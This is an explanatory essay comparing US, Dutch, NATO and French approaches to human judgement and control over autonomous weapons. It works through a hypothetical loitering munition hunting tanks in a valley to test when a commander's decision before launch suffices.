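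The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the United States told the UN that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement varies with the setting. Switching on a ship's anti-missile gun at the right moment may be enough, while an operator using a weapon over a town might have to approve every target. This flexibility is sensible, but it means the directive sets no minimum level of judgement, so an official who wants to field a doubtful weapon can always say that the level was appropriate for it.

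The directive's detailed rules are more restrictive. Weapons must be tested realistically against opponents who adapt, and be robust enough to minimise unintended engagements. Commanders and operators must be trained in what the weapon can do. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Senior officials review a weapon against these requirements before they approve it.

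The 2023 text is stricter than its predecessor on time and place. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. The 2023 version adds geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. The limit on area is important to the view that a commander can decide in advance, because a munition that stays within its time limit but drifts into the next valley is attacking people the commander never considered.

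The 2023 text exempts more weapons from senior review than the 2012 version. The earlier version exempted some supervised defensive systems that protected installations or platforms with people in them. The 2023 text keeps that exemption and extends it to supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so long as they fire at equipment rather than people.

These provisions may not all survive the update that Trump ordered. Just Security wanted the update to specify how tightly bounded a group of targets must be, and wanted the Pentagon to address software that plans operations and proposes courses of action to commanders. Such software complicates the idea of deciding in advance. If it proposes the valley, the hour and the tank model, and the commander merely accepts them, a human has still decided before launch, but with much less of the thinking that the argument relies on.

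### Miller's test of responsible command

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, wants to keep the term "meaningful human control" and define it as the control that a commander needs for responsible command. The law does not expect a commander to control each pull of a trigger. It expects her to plan properly, set reasonable limits, train her forces and act on violations. From this Miller derives three requirements for the design of an autonomous weapon:

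- Commanders must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces.
- They must be able to limit at least the time and the area in which it operates.
- They must be able to investigate why it did something unexpected.

He applies these to an imaginary weapon that finds enemy tanks and destroys them with guided missiles. In tests, the weapon is reliable, but it mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would.

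The enemy's tanks travel along main roads, some of which run through towns. The commander confines the weapon to stretches of road far from any town. She uses it when few civilians are driving and puts up roadblocks to keep them away.

A commander who chooses an empty stretch of road gives the weapon fewer chances to mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weapon recognises 19 tanks out of 20 and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. If ten tanks and 20 civilian vehicles use the road while it is operating, it will hit on average 9.5 tanks and 0.02 civilian vehicles. Near a town, with the same accuracy and the same ten tanks but 5,000 civilian vehicles, it will hit on average five civilian vehicles, which is about a third of all its strikes.

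She also has Apache attack helicopters, which might put fewer civilians at risk on the roads. But she wants them over the towns, where her infantry need support and human pilots are better at telling enemy forces from residents. The law requires her to choose the less harmful of two weapons only if both would achieve the advantage she seeks. Spreading the helicopters along the roads would not achieve it, so she may use the autonomous weapon there.

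Next, the commander wants to use the weapon closer to a town. Limits of time and area may no longer be enough, so she marks places it must not fire on, such as crowded districts, hospitals and religious buildings. US forces already use digital systems to protect such places from their own fire, and the weapon would need access to those systems.

Inside the town even this may fail, because the weapon cannot reliably distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles there. The commander then needs a person to select the targets, or at least to supervise the weapon and stop it if necessary. That person can also judge whether each strike would do too much harm to civilians, while the weapon aims and fires.

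Enemy jamming could cut off the person supervising the weapon, so the commander has to decide before launch what the weapon should do if the link fails. She can set it to continue if the mission would be lawful without supervision, but she must set it to stop attacking if only the supervision makes the mission lawful. If the weapon cannot be set this way and is open to jamming, she must plan as though nobody will be supervising it.

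By this test, the munition in the valley may keep searching after the jamming only if its commander would have been entitled to send it without a radio.

Miller is more moderate than the general argument, because he defends deciding in advance only where the commander can know enough about the place, and wants a human involved in each strike where she can't. His third requirement is also hard to meet, since a loitering munition destroys itself and cannot send home a record of what its sensors detected if jamming has cut the link. Miller thinks that commanders who cannot find out why a weapon behaved unexpectedly will have to restrict it heavily or stop using it.

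His account of unforeseen mistakes is weaker. He compares them to a fault in a satellite-guided bomb, for which nobody is to blame if the commander had good reason to trust the bomb. He says this excuse works only the first time, because the commander must then investigate and prevent a repetition. But software that classifies vehicles can make a new kind of mistake each time, so an army that has learned that its munition confuses excavators with tanks does not yet know whether it will do the same with combine harvesters.

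Miller calls the whole scheme "command responsibility", though most of it concerns the commander's own duties. The AIV and CAVV reject the idea that a weapon could count as a subordinate under the criminal-law doctrine of command responsibility.

### The Dutch councils in 2015

The Dutch government asked the two councils for advice in April 2015, and a joint committee led by a retired lieutenant general prepared the report. The report distinguishes the narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and engages a particular target, from the wider loop, which the councils define as starting with setting objectives. The councils thought an autonomous weapon could operate without humans in the narrow loop as long as humans played the decisive part in the wider one.

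They write that the weapon "does not make any decisions" and merely acts on human rules in response to its sensors, although a few lines earlier they say it decides which target to engage. The slip is understandable, since ordinary language has no good verb for what a target-seeking munition does. Their main point is that the real decision to use force comes earlier with an autonomous weapon. The commander makes it when ordering deployment and activation, whereas a rifleman makes it just before firing.

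A commander who decides in advance needs to know more than one who sends out riflemen. According to the AIV and CAVV, the commander must know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors, whether its criteria leave room for false targets and in which conditions its behaviour becomes uncertain. Uncertainty is less of a problem where there are only military targets. A commander should not deploy a weapon that does not suit the situation, and can be held accountable for doing so.

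The councils call this meaningful human control and take its components from work by Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists. People must make informed and conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, weapon and context, and they must have training and a properly tested weapon. Someone who presses a button whenever it lights up, knowing nothing else, does not have meaningful control, so the councils' standard can be stricter than requiring a human to press a button for every strike.

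Human Rights Watch and other campaigners had warned that nobody would be responsible for what autonomous weapons did. The councils replied that accountability would shift to the commander who deploys the weapon, and possibly to the person who activates it, without leaving a gap. They had a fairly good legal basis for this. Under Dutch criminal law, a commander who knowingly accepts a substantial risk that a deployment will lead to a war crime can be liable for that crime. Using a weapon in a situation it was not designed for, or leaving it to inadequately trained operators, could be evidence of such recklessness.

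But the councils' conclusion omits a qualification from their analysis. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and most scholars think this excludes recklessness. The councils accept that if these scholars are right, there is an accountability gap at that court. They answer that every national legal system has some version of recklessness, but this helps only if a state is willing to prosecute its own commanders.

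The councils also limited most of their predictions to ten years, a period that ended in 2025. They thought that weapons beyond even the wider loop, which would set their own objectives, were unlikely to appear for several decades.

### What the councils changed in 2021

The government asked for an update in 2020. In *Autonomous weapon systems: The importance of regulation and investment*, the AIV and CAVV (2021) urged it to seek an explicit international ban on fully autonomous weapons. They wanted tighter regulation of semi-autonomous weapons and more investment in them. They stopped using "in the loop" and its variants, which they said had not helped international efforts to clarify the concepts. They wanted human control at every stage from design and procurement to use, and thought that the more autonomous the weapon was, the earlier in the process this control should come.

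In 2021 the councils said that the law had not changed since 2015, but they reasoned from it differently. In 2015 they wrote that for at least ten years autonomous weapons would be unable to apply the law of war by themselves, and that this did not matter much because the people who deployed them would apply it. In 2021 they gave the same inability as a main reason for calling fully autonomous weapons unlawful. The two reports are compatible if "fully autonomous" in the later one means a weapon that no human has deployed within set limits, but the later report does not make clear whether it does.

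In 2015 the councils used the radar-hunting Harpy as an example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. In 2021 they listed it as semi-autonomous, following a category from the French defence ministry's ethics committee, because such a weapon cannot change the criteria that people have programmed into it. But they also adopted a five-level scale of autonomy. The top level covers weapons that select and attack targets based on goals set at the planning or activation stage, "without further human involvement". The councils say that humans have no control at this level and that such weapons are incompatible with the law. A Harpy searching for radars after launch and the munition in the valley both fit that description, so either could be lawful under the French category and forbidden under the scale.

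In their practical advice, the councils accept far-reaching autonomy for short periods, in small areas and against clearly defined targets, especially if a force keeps civilians away. They recommend that the weapon switch itself off if it runs longer or travels farther than planned, and that operators be able to monitor it remotely and intervene, particularly when it may kill. The last recommendation goes beyond the 2015 report, which defined an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop after launch and still concluded that commanders could use it lawfully.

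They were also less confident about accountability. In 2021 they accepted that nobody might be liable for a harmful outcome if everyone involved had done their part properly. They suggested a treaty that would make states pay for damage from technical failures regardless of fault. They noted that the commander could still face disciplinary or administrative sanctions under military law.

The councils only advise the government, but it took a similar position. In July 2022, the Netherlands and six other European states, including France and Germany, submitted a joint paper to the UN talks. They proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The Netherlands has continued to support this two-part approach. Under this proposal, the munition in the valley would probably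 be regulated rather than banned, because a commander within the chain of command sent it and set its limits.

### Which human decides what in NATO's targeting process

The wider loop can sound like a vague assurance that humans are involved somewhere. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, makes it more definite by going through the steps of the alliance's 2008 targeting doctrine and identifying the human decisions in each. Applied to the valley, they would look roughly like this:

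| Step | What people decide | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction, before the cycle starts | The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, sets strategic goals and approves broad sets of targets. | Enemy ground forces are an approved set. |
| 1. Analysis of goals | Staff turn the joint force commander's goals into effects and tasks. | The force must stop an armoured attack. |
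| 2. Target development | Staff choose, check, nominate and rank targets. | They name a tank model but no individual tank. |
| 3. Capability analysis | Staff compare weapons and reject those that cannot meet operational or legal requirements. | They compare the munition with artillery and aircraft. |
| 4. Assignment | The joint force commander matches weapons to targets and passes on restrictions. | The brigade receives the task and its limits. |
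| 5. Planning and execution | The unit plans in detail, its commander approves the attack and somebody launches the weapon. | The brigade commander checks for civilians, sets the hour and orders the launch. |
| 6. Assessment | Staff judge the results and whether to attack again. | Somebody finds out what the munition hit. |

The law imposes duties at several of these steps. In the second, if several targets would bring a similar advantage, staff must choose the one that endangers civilians least. In the third, they must discard a weapon if another would do the job with less harm. No rule requires the weapon itself to make these judgements. Roorda argues that compliance with the law depends on results, so a force may comply through the way it uses a weapon as well as through what the weapon can do.

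Roorda gives most weight to one moment in the fifth step, the point after which no human can influence the direct effects. For a sniper, it comes when the sniper pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, it comes when they no longer have time to do so. For a weapon that searches an area for tanks, Roorda puts it at launch, even though the weapon may not fire until much later.

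Whoever takes the process past that point must be convinced that the effects will stay within operational and legal limits. To judge this, the person needs to know the present situation, how the weapon works, what may change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is and what the rules require. Anyone who is not convinced should postpone or cancel the attack, or keep planning. Planners can shrink the area, shorten the time, collect more intelligence, cordon off the ground or choose another weapon. Roorda notes that, paradoxically, commanders may put tighter restrictions on a more sophisticated weapon because they understand less well how it will react.

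Until jamming in the valley cut the link, an operator could still call off the munition. The point of no return came when the link failed, at a moment no human chose. A commander who expects jamming must therefore treat the launch as the point of no return, or make sure the munition stops attacking when it loses contact.

Roorda's own description of the process also reveals a gap in his argument. He distinguishes targets that staff have fully developed, such as a particular vehicle at a known location, from those that belong to an approved set but that nobody has yet examined individually, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a force comes across one of the latter, it must collect more information and get approval from someone with authority over engagements, which NATO calls dynamic targeting. Units responding to an enemy attack do not need this approval, but a munition that searches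 for tanks is not responding to an attack, and it strikes a vehicle of the right type without the additional human check. The NATO process therefore includes many human decisions before launch, as Roorda says, but normally also one after the force has found its target. Roorda recommends limiting operations that lead to dynamic targeting, which reduces the problem, but he does not explain why the check can be left out.

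### Is the decision too remote from the strike?

A decision can contribute to a strike without being a decision about it. The munition would never have flown over the valley if the minister had not approved its purchase, but nobody would say that the minister decided to hit a tank there. Critics can ask why the brigade commander's order is different.

The wider loop is too broad to show whether a particular commander's decision was close enough to a particular strike. The councils defined it in 2015 as beginning with the formulation of objectives, so almost any weapon has a human in the loop. The only exception would be a weapon that chose its own objective, time and place of attack, and the councils could not see why a state would want one.

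The 2015 report also says that the decision to attack a specific target is "implicit" in the decisions to deploy and activate the weapon. This is plausible when the munition hits a tank of the right model, because the commander wanted it to hit such tanks. It is much less plausible when the munition hits an excavator, because a commander can accept the risk of that mistake without deciding to attack an excavator.

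Defenders of deciding in advance can reply that the time between activation and the strike calls for greater restraint, because the AIV and CAVV regard activation as the last moment at which anyone can consider distinction, proportionality and precaution. A commander cannot later cite that delay to claim that the consequences were unforeseeable. The two bodies add that attackers have long been remote from their targets. Fighter pilots often fire at aircraft that they see only on their instruments, and nobody has had a perfect view of every target since the invention of the catapult.

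Even Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who had called for a moratorium in 2013, saw some merit in the argument that a person who programs a weapon for a defined area and a limited period has already assessed necessity and proportionality. He thought this might be a useful way to interpret meaningful human control, although he opposed weapons that lacked such control even if they could save lives.

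The comparison with the catapult deals with delay, which is the easier part of the objection. A cruise missile may take two hours to reach a bridge, but it hits the bridge that somebody chose, whereas the commander in the valley chose only a description. How close that comes to choosing a target depends on what the commander knows. If scouts have counted twelve tanks in the valley and nothing that resembles them, "any tank of this model" picks out those twelve almost as well as a list would. If nobody knows what is in the valley, the commander has ordered a strike on whatever matches the description.

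The scattered tank formation in Just Security's hypothetical lies somewhere in between, because a human selected the tanks but the swarm may no longer be able to tell which ones they were.

The call for restraint makes the commander accountable for a poor decision to deploy, but being accountable for that decision does not mean the commander decided on each strike. The captain of the *Fitzgerald*, for example, was accountable for manoeuvres he never chose. Roorda's demand that the person at the point of no return be convinced of the effects comes closer to making each strike that person's decision, because it ties the decision to what the person knows about the particular place and weapon. It also rules out many launches that a loose reading of the wider loop would allow.

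### Refusing a more accurate weapon

Defenders can also point out that refusing to use an autonomous weapon is a choice too. If the weapon is more accurate than the alternatives, a commander who refuses it must answer for the people the less accurate weapon kills.

The duty of precaution supports this view. If two weapons would achieve the same advantage, the commander must use the one that endangers civilians less. Miller begins his tank example with a version of the weapon that makes far fewer mistakes than a human. He thinks a commander might use it with minimal controls, and that if it were exceptionally reliable, using it could even count as one of the precautions the law requires. Suppose that shelling the tanks in the valley would probably kill six villagers and that sending the munition would probably kill one. A commander who orders the shelling because they believe no machine should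 pick a target may have a serious moral reason, but still has to justify five more expected deaths.

How far this applies depends on what "more accurate" measures. Tests may count how often a weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks, but not whether it recognises a crew that has climbed out of a real tank to surrender. The legal duty also depends on what is feasible with the weapons available, and it allows for other needs. Miller's commander may use the autonomous weapon on the road even if her helicopters would be safer for civilians there, because her infantry need the helicopters elsewhere. The same reasoning would sometimes allow her to hold back the accurate weapon and use a less accurate one.

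Besides using artillery, the brigade commander could send the same munition and have an operator approve each target for as long as the link works. If the operator would catch some mistakes without much harm to the mission, the concern for accuracy favours having the operator. It favours letting the munition continue alone only when jamming or lack of time rules out an operator and the other options are using something cruder or letting the tanks through.

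## The French view that command must keep the assessment of the situation

The French defence ethics committee would also let a commander decide before launch and leave the individual strikes to a weapon. But it would require officers in the chain of command to assess the situation before they give the weapon its task, and to report on the results. Only they could change the task during the mission.

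The Comité d'éthique de la défense, France's defence ethics committee, set out this view in its opinion of 29 April 2021, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*. The committee's 18 members included two retired chiefs of staff, serving officers, academics and engineers, and its chairman came from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The opinion is advisory, but it supports a position that the government had already taken. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, renounced fully autonomous weapons.

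### SALA and SALIA

The committee is wary of calling any machine autonomous, because people, not the machine, write its rules, including any that let it depart from the others. The committee therefore uses the word only as roboticists do, for a machine that works out and carries out non-trivial actions by itself in a changing environment to meet a specification people have given it.

It therefore distinguishes two kinds of weapon. A SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*) can change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond the limits set for its use. It can then compute a decision to act without the command assessing the situation.

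A SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*) is a lethal weapon with some autonomy that stays under command. After assessing the situation, the command may, on its own responsibility, assign the weapon critical tasks such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, but only under certain conditions and within a limited space and time. The weapon must also have safeguards against faults and hijacking, and against the command giving up either the assessment of the situation or the report back.

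The munition in the valley would be a SALIA if it had those safeguards. It would be a SALA if it could decide, after finding no tanks, to search the next valley or attack lorries instead.

The committee does not trust good intentions alone, so the safeguards have to be in the weapon or in the organisation around it. It concedes that a weapon that exceeded its specification might occasionally bring an advantage, and that a command might then accept this. A commander who is losing a battle, for example, has an obvious reason to let a successful weapon continue.

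### What the command must keep

English-speaking officers call the assessment of the situation (*appréciation de situation*) the "estimate of the situation". In the valley, the commander would have to weigh the enemy's armour, the state of the brigade, the ground, the villagers, the jamming and the other weapons available. The assessment ends in a decision about how to accomplish the mission, which need not be a decision about any particular tank.

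The report back (*compte rendu*) is the account officers give their superiors of what has happened. The weapon can supply data for it, but the committee treats the report itself as a prerogative of the command. In the valley, the munition destroyed itself while its link was down, so somebody would have to send a drone or a patrol to look at the wreck. Otherwise the commander would have to guess how many tanks were left when making the next assessment.

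The French view does not require a human to decide on each engagement. Engagement is one of the listed tasks that the command may assign. The committee accepts that human control may consist of supervising high-level objectives, without directly controlling the weapon's combat actions, if the supervisors have enough information to follow the mission, predict what the weapon will do next and intervene if necessary. It lets the command decide the level of control for each weapon and context. The questions it drafted for the legal review of new weapons include whether the system must be able to open fire without human intervention and, if so, whether it must be able to fire on enemy people or only on enemy systems.

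The committee's reasons include the speed and number of attacking weapons. It expected missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound to become operational around 2030, and it worried about swarms of small armed drones, possibly sent by terrorists. A crew that had to approve every shot against either would probably lose.

Nine months earlier, two members of parliament had taken a stricter line. In *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, De Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020) wrote that a commander could leave part of a mission to a machine but could never entrust the decision to fire to an autonomous system, because the commander could then not evaluate the threat and weigh it against the rules of engagement, the terrain and the wider tactical situation. Commanders also had to be able to take back control at any moment, to give new orders or cancel old ones.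 An air force colonel, Loïc Rullière, told them that a decision to kill could not rest on mathematical rules.

The MPs and the committee both require the commander to assess the situation, but the MPs require it when somebody decides to fire, and the committee when somebody assigns the task. The MPs' version is hard to reconcile with some of their own evidence. They describe combat systems on French warships, in service since the 1960s, that can switch to an automatic mode against missiles, match weapons to targets and fire within a fraction of a second. The MPs class these systems as automated rather than autonomous, so their rule does not cover them. But no officer evaluates each missile in that fraction of a second, and the committee's version better explains why this is acceptable, since the captain assessed the situation before switching the mode on.

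### The grounds for refusing SALA

The committee wants France to refuse to use, make or export SALA. It argues that they would break the chain of command, violate a constitutional principle, put humanitarian law at risk and offend military ethics. These grounds are not equally strong, and some would also count against weapons the committee allows.

A chain of command consists of people who may give orders and people who answer for carrying them out. A weapon that rewrote its mission would act on an order that nobody had given. The French joint centre for doctrine (CICDE), whose definitions the committee reproduces, describes a fully autonomous system as one that is not subordinate to the military chain of command, so that nobody in the chain can control it or switch it off. The argument that such a weapon would break the chain of command is therefore partly circular, because the definition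 already places the weapon outside the chain.

The committee's choice of words suggests why a weapon that changes its task breaks the chain when the company commander who took the ford did not. A commander *delegates* authority to a subordinate commander but only *assigns* tasks to a machine, which is a thing and cannot bear responsibility. The company commander who changed the task by choosing the ford held authority and would have to answer for using it. If a SALA changed its task, the change would not have been made by anyone with that authority and responsibility.

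An opponent could reply that whoever fielded a weapon that could change its task thereby ordered the change. The committee itself insists that every rule a machine follows comes from humans, including rules that let it disregard other rules. To answer, the committee would have to say that permission to depart from an order is too open-ended to be an order. That seems right for a weapon that may choose any mission, but less so for one that may choose between two.

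The most distinctively French argument for this view is constitutional. Under the Constitution of 1958, the president guarantees national independence and the integrity of the territory (article 5) and is head of the armed forces (article 15). The government has the armed force at its disposal (article 20), and the prime minister is responsible for national defence (article 21). The Constitutional Council derived from these articles a principle that the state must have its armed force freely at its disposal (*nécessaire libre disposition de la force armée*). The committee cites two of the Council's decisions, from November 2014 and February 2015. One concerned serving personnel who wanted to sit on local councils, and the other concerned the confinement of soldiers as a disciplinary punishment. The principle helped to explain why soldiers may have fewer freedoms than other citizens, and neither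 decision was about weapons.

The committee itself extended the principle to machines. The reasoning is that if soldiers must give up some of their liberty so that elected leaders can rely on them, those leaders can hardly accept a weapon that picks its own mission. But the principle protects the government's freedom to use force as well as its power to restrain it. A government that knowingly bought a weapon able to adapt its own rules, and could still recall it, might claim that it was still deciding freely how to use its forces. The principle is therefore a strong argument against a weapon that nobody can recall, but a weaker one against a weapon that merely adapts. It has little bearing on individual strikes, since presidents and prime ministers rarely choose those.

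The committee's example on humanitarian law is a soldier who faces an armed person with the build of an adult and the features of a child. Soldiers resolve such cases differently depending on the context, the rules of engagement and many faint signals around them. The committee doubts that anyone could program a machine to do this. It may well be right, but a SALIA with fixed rules would do no better in the same situation. Officers can, however, keep a SALIA away from places where such encounters are likely, and can count on it to stay away. The argument therefore supports strict limits on place and target more than it supports a special objection to machines that change their rules.

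The ethical argument has a similar difficulty. The committee thinks that SALA would be contrary to the honour, dignity, restraint and humanity on which French soldiers base their service, and that letting a machine decide to open fire could cause an identity crisis in the forces. Yet a SALIA may open fire too, and the committee does not consider that alone contrary to military honour. It also warns that soldiers using SALIA may feel less involved in the killing, trust the machine blindly or lose the will to take back control. If these worries justify refusing SALA, the committee needs to explain why they justify only safeguards for SALIA. Its best answer is that a soldier who set the limits of a mission has something definite to feel responsible for.

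### The rules in practice

Several of the committee's 25 recommendations work as operating rules. Suppose the brigade commander sends twenty drones into the valley instead of one munition. The drones are authorized to attack one model of tank for one hour. After ten minutes, one of them finds a rocket launcher preparing to fire on the brigade. The commander did not foresee the launcher, and the drones are not authorized to attack it.

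| Recommendation | The rule | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| R6 | The command sets a frame for each mission: the objective, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement. A SALIA may not operate without one or depart from it by itself. | The drones may attack the tanks but not the launcher. |
| R7 | However urgent the situation, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly validate a new frame. | The drone reports the launcher, and the swarm leaves it alone until an answer comes. |
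| R5 | Only the chain of command may change the objectives of a mission in progress or cancel it. The command systematically evaluates the consequences of lethal action. | The brigade commander may add the launcher to the targets or call the drones back. Afterwards, staff find out what they hit. |
| R8 | One SALIA may not assign another a mission beyond the original frame unless the chain of command validates it. | The drone cannot send the others after the launcher. Nothing stops them from sharing out the tanks. |
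| R9 | The forces must define when a weapon may learn during a mission and use what it has learned to compute new tasks. | A drone that has seen tanks hidden under straw may start to look for straw only if those conditions allow it. |
| R17 | Mechanisms must guarantee human control over the use of the weapon, including emergency deactivation where appropriate. | An officer can stop the attack if villagers start walking among the tanks. |

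The brigade commander's approval isn't always enough to make the launcher a target. Under another recommendation (R18), the command may freely modify a mission, but changing a weapon's domain of use requires a controlled technical and operational process. The commander can add the launcher to the mission in seconds if engineers have qualified the drones to recognise launchers. Otherwise, no officer in the valley should be able to authorise the attack, even if rockets are about to land.

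The committee is least settled about learning. It worries that a weapon that keeps learning during a mission could behave in ways nobody wanted, and it favours postponing the learning until people can check the data. But in R9 it asks only for conditions and does not forbid the practice.

When the link is down, nobody can receive the alert, so under these rules the swarm has to ignore the launcher and the brigade is hit by the rockets. A human company commander would have attacked the launcher without asking, and his superiors would have praised him. The French rules exclude this kind of initiative so that the machine never widens its own mission.

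The commander can recover some of it by writing a wider frame. An order to attack "tanks and anything preparing to fire on the brigade" would have covered the launcher, if the drones could reliably recognise preparations to fire. The recommendations stop the weapon from widening the frame but do little to stop a commander from setting a very wide one at the start. How wide it can be depends on the quality of the assessment and on what "limited" means for space and time, and the committee gives no figures.

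Losing contact does not in itself end the mission. Under the CICDE's definition, a semi-autonomous system that involuntarily loses its link must keep strictly to the last frame it received. The frame may require it to return, or to wait for contact once the mission is complete. A force may also cut the link on purpose, for example to avoid detection. The possible safeguards the committee mentions include self-destruction on loss of contact, adapted to the weapon's speed and operating environment, as well as permanent communication, tracking the weapon's position and a way to interrupt the manoeuvre. In the committee's view, the munition in the valley could therefore lawfully have carried on if its orders provided for that. The Dutch councils asked for more in the same year, recommending that operators be able to intervene remotely.

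The French rules have more trouble with a different surprise. Suppose the drones find the tanks they are looking for, but a column of refugees has stopped beside the tanks. The tanks are inside the frame, so R7 does not clearly require an alert. The swarm would obey its orders while acting on an assessment that had become wrong. A fresh assessment would matter most in this case. Officers could have included a constraint about nearby civilians, and the committee's annex of questions for reviewers covers what a weapon should do when it is uncertain about its targets or about collateral damage, but a question in an annex is weaker than a rule.

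### When software helps with the assessment

The 2021 opinion excludes software that only helps people decide, on the ground that it is not itself lethal. This leaves a gap, because a commander can simply accept the software's assessment. The committee dealt with this later in *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), which covers military AI in general. Its examples include software that picks out objects of interest in satellite images, systems that simulate a plan against possible enemy moves, and a program that helps the crew of a Griffon armoured vehicle by drawing a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away.

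Under Principle 8, human decisions about such systems depend on the context, such as whether the environment is hostile, and are subordinate to the assessment of the situation. Command is responsible for that assessment at every level, from strategic to tactical. Principle 9 adds that people should make the decision at the appropriate level and report it to the authority above. Reports now cover the decision to rely on a machine as well as the results.

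Recommendation 6 is for systems whose degree of automation the command and its delegates can raise or lower. A ship's captain might let software engage incoming missiles during a mass attack, then require approval for each shot once the attack is over. Recommendation 9 is that the forces formalise who is responsible for command, control and execution, whatever functions the system performs.

The 2025 opinion is somewhat more permissive about speed. After observing the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, the committee concluded that forces would have to automate tasks to cope with saturation attacks and intense combat. It also wants tools robust enough to offer a mentally overloaded decision-maker reliable "reflex solutions".

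At the same time, the committee insists that a commander may reject what the system proposes, whether because of their own assessment, experience or intuition, or after a conversation with the staff. Doubt about the machine is legitimate, and a commander who is unsure should check when possible. Both demands are reasonable, but an overloaded officer is least likely to doubt a reflex solution or have time to check it. The committee relies on training to address this problem. It wants soldiers to keep the skills to fight without the software, which would at least leave them something to compare its answers with.

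### Does the refusal cover any real weapon?

The most common objection to the French position is that France has renounced a weapon that does not exist. The committee comes close to saying this when it notes that the definitions used by the joint doctrine centre and by French diplomats describe an extreme degree of autonomy, with no subordination or human control. De Ganay and Gouttefarde use a similarly strict definition. They adopt a scale from L0, a weapon under full remote control, to L5, and count only L5 as a SALA. An L5 weapon selects its targets and fires, and people can stop it only by destroying it. An L4 weapon also selects its targets and fires, but it does not count as a SALA because a supervisor can switch it off.

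This excludes weapons that many people would call autonomous. The MPs say the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North, can fire without human intervention. They exclude it because it can do so only under conditions that people programmed beforehand, and because it cannot move. They exclude Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx because these respond automatically to known threats and cannot adapt to a changed environment.

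The MPs also think that fully autonomous weapons have no operational value. They report only two imagined uses, by terrorists and by a retreating army that leaves the weapons behind like a minefield. A critic can fairly conclude that France loses nothing by renouncing such weapons. The MPs acknowledge that narrow definitions of autonomous weapons suit the major military powers, including France, while campaigners prefer broad ones.

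It is also unclear whether the category makes sense. The committee mentions experts who regard a weapon that modifies its own programming as a contradiction in terms, because a person must have programmed it to do so. The committee also accepts that a SALIA may carry learning software that can change its assigned rules, or those of another SALIA, during a mission. A weapon that changes its rules is therefore a SALA only if the change takes it outside its frame, which depends on how broadly someone drew that frame.

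A weapon that is not a SALA must still meet the conditions for a SALIA to be acceptable, and these conditions apply to weapons that exist. For example, a munition with fixed rules might hunt tanks across a whole province for a month after officers have assessed only one valley. It is not a SALA, because it never rewrites its rules. But it does not meet the conditions for a SALIA either, because nobody assessed the situation across the area where it operates, and a month in a province is hardly a limited space and time. The committee has no name for such a weapon and gives French forces no permission to use one.

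The 2021 opinion uses Phalanx, which the MPs set aside, as an example of the risks of SALIA. If such a gun shot down a non-hostile aircraft, investigators would have to ask who chose to deploy it there, whether that followed doctrine, and whether anyone had known of and recorded the risk of such an error. The committee wants the forces to map these responsibilities before an accident. This mapping matters more to a captain who uses the gun today than the refusal of SALA does.

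This reply works reasonably well inside France if the ministry follows the advice, but less well abroad. A treaty that prohibited only SALA would leave each state to write its own conditions for everything else, and other states might not require an assessment or a report. The joint paper that France signed in 2022 partly answers this, since it would regulate the remaining weapons too, but the difference in definitions would remain. The committee notes in its own annex that some weapons the ICRC calls autonomous are only semi-autonomous in French terms, and that this affects how people classify certain weapons already in service.

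## The view that a human must decide on each attack

Under the French rules, officers who have assessed the situation may leave every engagement in the valley to the munition. Supporters of meaningful human control want a person to decide on each attack. Some mean every strike, but the best-known versions of this view require less.

### What the demand has meant since 2010

In September 2010, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics founded in 2009, held a workshop in Berlin on armed robots. Its participants issued a statement calling it unacceptable for machines to control, determine or decide on the use of force in war. They wanted at least one person to be personally and legally responsible for each such decision. Taken literally, their statement rules out the dive in the valley, because software determined that the munition would hit that vehicle.

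Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that armed forces have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined, "in each and every case", that doing so is morally and legally legitimate.

Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, in a paper on British policy that called for such control over individual attacks. That November it set out what such control required. The people responsible needed enough information about the target area and why a particular object had become a target. One of them had to start the attack by a positive action, and they had to be accountable for the outcome.

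By 2016 Article 36 had accepted that one attack could include several uses of force against several objects. But it argued that an attack must have limits in space and time. Otherwise a single order could cover an ever larger operation, and the legal judgement a commander must make would apply to less and less of what happened. ICRAC's guidelines of 2018 also refer to "a specific attack", but they require the commander to be able to notice changes after planning it and to stop it quickly. The brigade commander could not do either of these things once the link had failed.

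Heather Roff, an American scholar who developed the idea of meaningful human control in a 2016 paper with Richard Moyes of Article 36, says that it means processes and rules, not physical control of the weapon. On her reading, a commander can exercise much of this control before launch, through testing, training, orders and limits. Her view is fairly close to that of Miller, who defines the term by what responsible command requires. Campaigners who use the phrase to demand physical control of the weapon are therefore asking for more than Roff did.

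The main campaign, an international coalition called Stop Killer Robots, now focuses mostly on types of weapon. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

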